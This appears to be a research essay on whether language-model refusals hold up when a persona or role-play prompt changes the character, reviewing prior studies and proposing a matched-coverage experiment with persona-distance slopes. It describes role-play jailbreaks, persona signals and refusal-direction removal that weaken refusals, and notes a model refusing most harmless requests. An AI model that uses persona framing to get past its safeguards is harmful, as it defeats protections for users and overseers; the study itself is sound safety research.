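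Researchers trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse grade-school math problems, using 8,790 examples with varied refusal wording. After training, the smaller model refused 95.1% of such problems and the larger one 95.5%. They also trained other copies to refuse biology questions, but those questions were about biosecurity, so a taboo on answering them could already have existed before this training.

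The math result shows that coverage can produce a strong refusal without a taboo. The coverage probably had to overcome a strong tendency to answer, since assistants spend much of their training learning to solve math problems. A taboo might still be necessary for a refusal to survive role-play.

It is also hard to explain this refusal as something a character would choose. Few people in novels or on forums help with almost everything but refuse to do math. Marks and colleagues thought that post-training was more likely to build a separate mechanism for a rule that no ordinary character would follow, and refusing only math is such a rule. If they are right, a Llama model trained to refuse math might keep refusing when it plays a pirate, because the refusal was never part of the assistant's character.

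The coverage explanation suggests the opposite. The wording of the refusals varied, but the requests were all plain math problems, so the category had high density and little variety of framing. A refusal rate of 95.1% corresponds to a margin of 3.0. If a persona prompt lowered the margin by 5, as in the earlier examples, the model would refuse only about 12% of the problems.

The researchers also told the models in the system message not to answer math questions. The 8-billion-parameter model then refused 69.5% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 99.6%. In the larger model, this instruction produced more refusals than thousands of training examples did, so a high refusal rate on plain questions is weak evidence of whether refusals come from training or from an instruction. A refusal that depends on the system message could vanish if a persona prompt replaced the instruction, while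 a trained refusal would at least still be in the weights.

### What remains untested

None of the five experiments gave several categories equal refusal data and then tested them under different characters.

| Experiment | Refusal data | What the researchers varied | Nearest thing to a persona test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Pinal and colleagues | Many categories or only one | Category and ethical outlook | None |
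| Merzouk and colleagues | None for harmful requests | Personality statements | General attacks |
| Pang and colleagues | The same 240 requests | Safe role or no role | Role-play-style attacks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Dilemmas or advice, not refusals | Reasons, setting and character | A different name for the AI |
| Nikolić and colleagues | One harmless topic | Training or instruction | None |

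The broad models that Del Pinal and colleagues trained come closest to having equal data for each category, because their safety examples were spread at random over the categories. Still, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 3% for the mixed group of other harms to 12% for cybercrime, where Llama-2-7B was also weak. This could mean that something besides coverage makes cybercrime harder to defend against, but a random spread doesn't guarantee equal numbers, and the helpful-only model's answers were already more harmful in some categories than in others.

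Pang and colleagues kept the harmful requests equal between two training methods but not between categories, and they reported role-play results for all categories combined. The earlier work that trained models on 100 personas and tested them on new ones compared training methods in the same way. Researchers have matched the refusal data in some experiments and changed the character in others, but they haven't yet measured whether categories with matched data lose the same amount of refusal margin when the character changes.

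The narrow models would be an easy place to start, since Del Pinal and colleagues have published the code needed to rebuild them. A model trained only on harassment learns some refusals from examples, and refusal also spreads to other categories. If the refusals in other categories came entirely from training that selected a more careful assistant character, they should disappear when the model convincingly plays a villain instead. If they survived, that selection couldn't be the whole explanation.

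## A matched-coverage experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose a model gets exactly the same refusal training for several categories of request. The coverage explanation predicts that a change of character will weaken refusals equally in every category, while the layered-character explanation predicts that refusals in some categories may barely change. No published study appears to have tested this directly, although researchers ran parts of the test in 2026. The design below is a proposal, and a pilot study would probably change some of its numbers.

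### The model and the categories

The starting model should have no refusal training, and its training data should be public so that researchers can check what that data contains about each category. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used DataDecide, a public collection of base models that meet both conditions. For each of 25 mixtures of pretraining text, DataDecide includes three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the text. The experiment could use six of these models, three from each of two mixtures.

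Researchers would first train each base model to follow instructions, using data with all refusals removed. They should then check that the resulting helpful-only models can stay in character, because a model this small may not be able to play a convincing villain. If it can't, the experiment needs a larger model. In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a set of open base models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The set includes only one pretraining run of each size, and more would be expensive. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the largest model takes about a week on 16 eight-GPU machines, while the smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes a day on one machine.

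The experiment could use five harmful categories, such as terrorism, malicious software, fraud, harassment and invasion of privacy, and five harmless ones, such as arithmetic, chemistry homework, chess, gardening and film trivia. Nikolić and colleagues have shown that models can learn to refuse arithmetic about 95% of the time. Many questions on harmless topics have known answers, which makes it easier to tell whether a model that doesn't refuse has kept its abilities.

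Researchers can randomly assign training examples to categories, but not taboos, so they would have to measure how taboo each category is in the base and helpful-only models, using the least scrupulous characters those models can play. They could, however, vary how taboo a task's wording is. Nikolić and colleagues rewrote arithmetic problems to mention harmful things such as bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. They also made versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone didn't make the problems too hard. Comparing the two versions in a helpful-only model would show how much reluctance the harmful wording causes when the task stays the same.

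### Rotating the refusal training

In each training run, a category would get 0, 100 or 1,000 refusals. These would use either a single framing, such as a plain question, or ten framings. In the table below, each letter stands for one harmful and one harmless category.

| Run | No refusals | 100, one framing | 100, ten framings | 1,000, one framing | 1,000, ten framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
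| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| 2 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 3 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 4 | D | E | A | B | C |
| 5 | E | A | B | C | D |

After five runs, every category has had every kind of training once. If one category's refusals still hold up better on average, the number and variety of its examples can't be the reason. Every run also contains 4,400 refusals, so no model trains on more refusals than another. Researchers should reshuffle the letters for each base model, because otherwise the same categories would always be trained alongside each other.

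They would do each of the five runs twice. In the assistant-voice runs, the assistant gives every refusal. The many-voice runs use the same requests, but persona prompts assign other characters, who refuse in their own words. Voices are part of variety, but they need their own comparison because they bear most directly on role-play. Li and colleagues trained on 100 personas and tested on others, and the many-voice runs should do the same. With six base models, this would produce 60 trained models.

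The templates in *How I Aligned Your Model* would help keep the requests comparable across categories. To make them, a language model replaces the harmful words in a request with labeled slots and writes two paraphrases of the result. Filling each of the three versions five times gives up to 15 variants of one request, and filling the slots with harmless words gives matching harmless requests. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so researchers would have to check the harmless requests by hand. All variants of a request should also go in the same set, either training or test.

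The dataset used in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) could supply some of the requests. It has 700 training and 500 test examples in each of five harm categories, plus the same number of harmless requests. The categories are equal in size but may differ in framing or difficulty.

The refusals must also be alike across categories. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that replacing one stock refusal with 15 different wordings made models answer harmless requests that look dangerous more often. Dropping the refusal sentence and keeping only the explanation helped even more. If the refusals in one category had more varied wording or better explanations, its results could differ for that reason alone. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) avoids part of this problem by drawing every refusal at random from the same 20 sentences and including two harmless requests for each harmful one. The proposed experiment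 could do both.

Another set of runs could test refusals rooted in the assistant's character. Researchers would keep the harmful requests the same and add questionnaires and everyday scenarios that give the assistant stable values, as Pang and colleagues did. These runs need a comparison in which the assistant learns the opposite traits, because the evidence on such training conflicts. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), an early paper on training with personality statements, reports that reversing the answers gave worse protection than the baseline. In later experiments by Merzouk and colleagues, however, even training on reversed answers reduced harmful responses. The model in the early paper also refused 97.3% of the harmless requests in a test of prompts that look dangerous, so a low rate of harmful responses alone would not show that good character was responsible.

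### Testing under other characters

The next step is to grade personas by their distance from the assistant, using Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis as the scale. In their three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant tend to lie near the assistant, while bards and ghosts lie far away. The roles' positions along the main direction of variation correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Researchers should measure the distances in each helpful-only model before refusal training, which might change them.

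The test needs to vary how kind the characters are as well as their distance from the assistant, since an angel and a demon can be equally far from it. It could use five distances from 0 to 1, with the default assistant at 0 and both a kind character and a cruel one at each of the other four. Another model would judge whether each answer was fully in character. Answers that weren't would stay in the main analysis, because discarding them could remove the refusals the experiment is studying, but they would also need a separate count.

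The persona prompt should only describe a character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, a persona description alone raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by only 0.3. The experiment needs some personas with a much larger effect, or there would be little to explain. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one, as in that study, would show whether a persona changes the model's response to harm or its willingness to answer requests in general.

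Researchers should also test text in which the assistant isn't speaking. Nguyen (2026) ran part of this test in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, which extends the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues to three families of open models. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, then used both task orders and both coin assignments for every pair, which gave 400 unfinished messages.

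Base models mostly gave the two sides of the coin about equal odds, while most chat models gave the harmless task a higher probability. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, gave it an average of 83%. This bias was usually stronger in larger models. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was absent after training on demonstrations and appeared with preference tuning. It never appeared in Olmo 3 32B Think, whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning, not the assistant's conduct.

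Each run in the proposed experiment should therefore include preference pairs as well as demonstrations, both matched across categories. An experiment with demonstrations alone might find no layering because it left out the stage that produces it. Orgad and colleagues also found that the deeper change in the smaller Olmo 3 model came with preference tuning.

Nguyen also tested models after fine-tuning on bad advice. This training changed only the assistant's answers, yet in Llama 3.1 8B two kinds of bad advice reversed the coin-flip preference, making the model favor the harmful task. The preference therefore seems to follow the assistant's character even when the user is speaking. Nguyen notes that the assistant's traits could be leaking into the user's text, or training could have changed the underlying predictor. Testing other characters, which the study doesn't do, might help separate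 these possibilities.

The harmless categories would make the coin flip more informative. If a model has learned to refuse chess, researchers could offer it a choice between chess and gardening. People don't disapprove of chess or avoid it in ordinary conversation, so a preference for gardening would have to come from the refusal training. Rotating the categories would show whether the preference reversed when the model learned to refuse gardening instead.

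### The slope test

The main analysis asks how quickly each category's refusal margin falls as the persona moves away from the assistant. For category $k$ in run $r$ under persona $p$, a simple model is

$$m_{k,r,p} = \alpha + \beta_D \log_{10}(1 + D_{k,r}) + \beta_V V_{k,r} + \beta_T T_k - s_k d_p.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline, $D$ is the number of refusals, $V$ is their variety, and $T$ is the strength of the taboo. $d_p$ is the persona's distance from the assistant, and the slope $s_k$ is how much category $k$'s margin falls from the assistant to the most distant persona. Researchers would fit the assistant-voice and many-voice runs separately.

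The coverage explanation predicts that all categories will have the same slope once density, variety and taboo are matched. Variety may well change the slope, but every category gets the same mix of training over the rotation, so its effect should average out. The layered-character explanation predicts that some slopes will stay near zero while others are large.

For example, suppose two matched categories both start at a margin of 6, so the model refuses 99.75% of requests in each. If both have a slope of 5, the most distant persona lowers both margins to 1 and both refusal rates to 73.1%. If one has a slope of 1 instead, its margin falls to 5 and its refusal rate to 99.3%.

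| Distance from the assistant | Refusals, slope of 5 | Refusals, slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| 0.25 | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.75 | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% |

Halfway along the scale, the two categories still differ by less than three percentage points. A test that used only mild personas could easily miss the difference.

Researchers should decide in advance how small a slope must be to count as near zero. They might require the whole confidence interval to lie below a quarter of the median slope. Without such a rule, a supporter of either explanation could choose a threshold after seeing the results.

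A flat slope in the many-voice runs would show that refusals can become independent of character, but broad coverage could have caused this. In the assistant-voice runs, the model never saw another character refuse, so a flat slope in one category but not in others with the same training would be much better evidence for a layer that coverage doesn't explain. If slopes were steep in all the assistant-voice runs and flat in all the many-voice runs, the layer would exist, but coverage would explain it.

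A persona prompt might remove only the margin that refusal training added, in which case a category with a strong taboo would lose less. The fairest comparisons are therefore between categories with similar taboos, such as chess and gardening. If a persona instead acts as a single gate, categories with larger starting margins will lose more, so researchers should check whether the slopes still differ among categories with the same starting margin.

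A content filter would produce a floor rather than a flat slope, and fitting a straight line to the results could hide the floor. Researchers should therefore also plot the margin at each distance and include some characters who would agree to anything.

### What each mechanism predicts

The next table gives predictions for six possible causes of a refusal that survives role-play. For each cause, the last column names another that no single test can separate from it.

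| Cause | Harmful and harmless categories with equal refusal data | As the persona moves away from the assistant | Text with no assistant | Not separable in one test from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Similar slopes | Margin starts higher, then falls as usual | Depends on how far the refusals generalize | Persona leakage |
| Variety | Similar slopes | Margin falls more slowly | Holds if the training framings were broad enough | Content filter |
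| Taboo | Harmful categories hold better | Margin falls no lower than in the base model | Same as the base model | Character-rooted refusal |
| Content filter | Depends on what the filter recognizes | Margin falls, then levels off above the base model | Holds at a similar level | Variety |
| Persona leakage | Similar slopes | Margin falls steadily, along with other assistant traits | Remains in part | Density |
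| Character-rooted refusal | Refusals spread more among harmful categories | Margin falls to the base model's level for that persona | Same as the base model | Taboo |

Density and persona leakage both produce a margin that starts high and falls. Comparing the runs with 100 and 1,000 refusals would help separate them. In the earlier toy model, ten times as many examples add about 2.3 to the assistant's margin. The villain's margin should also rise by about 2.3 if a persona prompt subtracts a fixed amount, but by only about 1.15 if half of the assistant's refusal training leaks to the villain. A gate could produce the smaller rise too, so researchers would also have to measure whether traits such as politeness fade at the same rate as the refusals.

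To distinguish the effect of variety from that of a content filter, researchers could look at the categories trained with only one framing in the assistant-voice runs. If refusals level off even there, that would suggest a filter that doesn't need varied training. If they level off only after varied training, the network may still have developed a filter, but variety would be the cause.

A taboo exists before refusal training, so the helpful-only model should already show it. A refusal rooted in the assistant's character appears only after training and should spread to categories that had no refusals in that training run. It should disappear when the model plays a villain instead of the assistant. Del Pinal and colleagues observed this spread with plain requests, without role-play, and the "no refusals" column of the rotation would test whether it survives role-play.

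The harmless topics also help distinguish between two earlier ideas. If refusals last because of taboos, the refusal to discuss chess should fail sooner than the refusal to help with fraud. If training instead builds a separate mechanism for rules that no ordinary character would follow, the refusal to discuss chess might outlast the others.

### Equal counts are not equal information

Two categories can have the same number of refusals and still differ in how much the model learns from them. In the toy model, an example that the model already refuses with probability $p$ has an effect proportional to $1-p$, so a rough measure of the information in a set of refusals is

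$$I = \sum_i (1-p_i).$$

At the start of training, a model that refuses 99% of the time on a set of 1,000 examples would be expected to fail to refuse 10 times, while one that refuses half the time on a set of 100 would be expected to fail 50 times. Researchers could choose requests so that the expected number of failures is similar across categories, though the match will get worse as training changes the model. They should also report results for sets matched only by number of examples, because matching by difficulty could force them to use unusual requests in the categories with strong taboos.

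Refusals can also differ in ways that a plain refusal rate doesn't measure. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) ran part of the proposed test of variety on a harmless topic. Labunets trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 chemistry prompts, keeping the prompts the same but using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words in the refusals. Labunets stopped each training run when the model first refused at least 60% of the time, then removed the refusal direction from the model's activations. This weakened refusals less when the training refusals had more varied openings.

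The mathematics suggests why. For an example whose refusal starts with the word $r_i$, the gradient of the loss on that first word at the last layer is

$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i,$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the vector that the model uses to score that word, $W$ contains these vectors for all words, and $p_i$ is the model's predicted probabilities. When every refusal begins with "I", all the gradients share the term $-w_{r_i}$ and push the activations in much the same way. Different first words spread the change over more directions, so removing a single direction does less damage.

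Labunets didn't test persona prompts, so this result doesn't show whether varied openings help against them. The study also varied the answers, not the framings or voices of the requests. But two of its models could refuse equally often and still differ in how well their refusals withstood an intervention. An experiment that matched only the number of requests and the refusal rate could mistake such a difference for layering.

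### Categories overlap

Training a model to refuse requests in one category strengthens its refusals in others, and some of the same weights produce harmful answers in different categories. In the proposed experiment, a model trained on 1,000 refusals about terrorism may therefore become better at refusing requests about malicious software, even if its training run includes no refusals about malicious software. This would make the slopes look more alike and so favor the coverage explanation.

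Researchers can reduce spillover between categories by removing requests that belong to two of them, as Orgad and colleagues did. They could then measure the remaining spillover in the categories that had no refusals in training. The harmless topics should overlap less, since learning to refuse chess questions probably teaches a model little about refusing gardening questions, though it might make the model more reluctant in general.

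### Ceilings and floors

If a model refuses nearly everything, researchers could again compare the log-probabilities of a short refusal and a short agreement. When Nguyen asked models directly which of two tasks they preferred, the models chose the harmless one in all 1,200 comparisons, but the log-odds still showed which harmful tasks they were least likely to choose. The log-probability comparison depends on the wording of the two replies, so researchers should check it against full answers under personas that lower the refusal rate to perhaps 50–90%.

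Labunets avoided the ceiling by comparing models when they first reached a refusal rate of 60%. The proposed experiment could use this comparison as an additional check but not as its main analysis, because a category that reached 60% in fewer training steps would have received less training, and coverage would no longer be equal.

Even when measured in log-odds, a flat slope can be misleading. In the results from Maple and colleagues, the attacks raised unsafe answers about child sexual exploitation from 5.2% to 14.8%, which lowered the log-odds of a safe answer by about 1.1. For sexual content, unsafe answers fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. A researcher looking only at the slope would conclude that refusals of sexual content are independent of the attack, even though they were among the weakest to begin with. Unsafe answers may have fallen because the attacks made the judge less accurate or the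 models less able to answer. Researchers should therefore interpret a flat slope as independence only when the category starts with a large margin and the helpful-only model can still answer requests in that category in character.

The experiment also needs a judge that can recognize refusals in different styles. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for stock phrases misses refusals after fine-tuning, and misses more in some models than in others because their styles differ. This would be a serious problem in the many-voice runs, where a pirate and a librarian refuse in different words. A trained classifier such as WildGuard, which Ettinger and colleagues use to assess refusals in Olmo 3, should do better, but researchers would still need to compare its labels with human ones for each character.

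### Runs and categories are the units of replication

Testing thousands of requests on one model shows precisely how that model behaves, but another model with the same training might behave differently. To measure this variation, Chang and colleagues gave identical safety training to 150 models from 75 pretraining runs and collected 20 answers from each model to 3,212 harmful requests framed as attacks.

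Two models from the same pretraining run failed to refuse nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same text and 0.779 for models pretrained on different text. So changing only the random seed changed which requests models failed to refuse almost as much as changing both the seed and the text. The text mattered more for how often models failed to refuse. It accounted for about 49% of that variation, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of examples in post-training for 19%, though these figures are very uncertain.

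The proposed experiment therefore has to repeat the training and not just the testing. If slopes vary by $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ between runs and by $\sigma_{\text{req}}$ between requests, the standard error with $R$ runs and $n$ requests per run is about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{req}}^2}{Rn}}.$$

If the two values are 1 and 3, one run with 1,000 requests gives an error of 1.0, while six runs with 100 requests each give 0.43, even though they use fewer requests in total. Adding requests to a single run could never bring the error below 1.

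Each comparison should use a single base model, so that differences in pretraining don't affect the result. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* follows a similar rule. It draws a new sample of training data for each of its five repetitions, but uses the same sample for every method within a repetition.

An experiment with five harmful categories would also give only weak evidence about harmful requests in general, however many requests each category contained. The evidence would be weakest for the effect of taboo, which varies only between categories. The coverage effects are easier to estimate because the rotation changes coverage within every category.

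### Small models may not represent large ones

Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run mattered at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, so the result doesn't seem specific to one size. But Nguyen found that the preference for harmless tasks outside the assistant's turn generally grew with scale, so an experiment on small models could miss a layer that exists in large ones.

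A reduced version on larger models would be a useful check. It might include only the categories with the flattest and steepest slopes, and only the runs with one framing or many voices. Open models are now large enough. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the research institute IFM released six models in September 2026, the largest with 375 billion parameters, together with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers would probably have to start from a checkpoint saved before any refusal training. Agreement with the small models would be reassuring, but disagreement would be hard to interpret because there would be only one pretraining run of each size.

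### Counting coverage in an open model

The test suggested earlier would take less work. It ranks categories by their coverage in existing refusal data, then measures their margins under different personas. Olmo 3 would suit this test because Ettinger and colleagues released its checkpoints as well as its training data. Repeating the measurement on the checkpoints after each training stage (demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning) would show when any differences appeared.

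With ten categories, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so a modest effect of coverage could go undetected. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that coverage is the cause, because taboos could also produce it.

Researchers could use models from Chang and colleagues to get around the problem of taboos. To check whether their findings depended on one safety dataset, Chang and colleagues retrained three of their base models, replacing the original safety demonstrations with the same number of examples from other public sources. The two datasets presumably cover some categories unequally. Researchers could calculate how much coverage each category gained or lost, then see whether its slope changed accordingly. Since both versions use the same base models, differences in taboo should largely cancel out. The replacement data may also differ in framing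 and answer quality, so the measure of coverage would have to include more than the number of examples.

### Measuring the persona gate by category

Another inexpensive test would repeat the experiment by Zhong and Li with several weaker persona signals and sort the results by category. For a signal of strength $a$, the slope $g_k$ in

$$m_k(a) = m_k(0) - g_k a$$

would show how strongly the gate affects category $k$.

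Llama refused 97.4% of the requests without the signal, a margin of 3.6 in log-odds. Suppose a weaker signal lowers the refusal rate to 50% in most categories, which reduces the margin by 3.6. A category whose gate is only a fifth as sensitive would lose about 0.7 and still refuse 95% of requests. With six categories of about 52 requests each, the standard error of the margin at a refusal rate near 50% is about 0.28, so a difference this large would be easy to detect.

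The test should also use the directions that Zhong and Li found for traits such as evil. It should count incoherent answers separately, because a category with many of them could otherwise look protected or unprotected depending on how the judge scores them.

Nobody matched the refusal training of these models across categories, so if the persona signal lowered the margin more in some categories than in others, we couldn't tell whether coverage or something else caused the difference. It would be more informative if the signal lowered the margin by the same amount in every category, from violence to fraud. There would then be little sign of category-specific layers of character in these models, at least in the late network layers where the signal acts.
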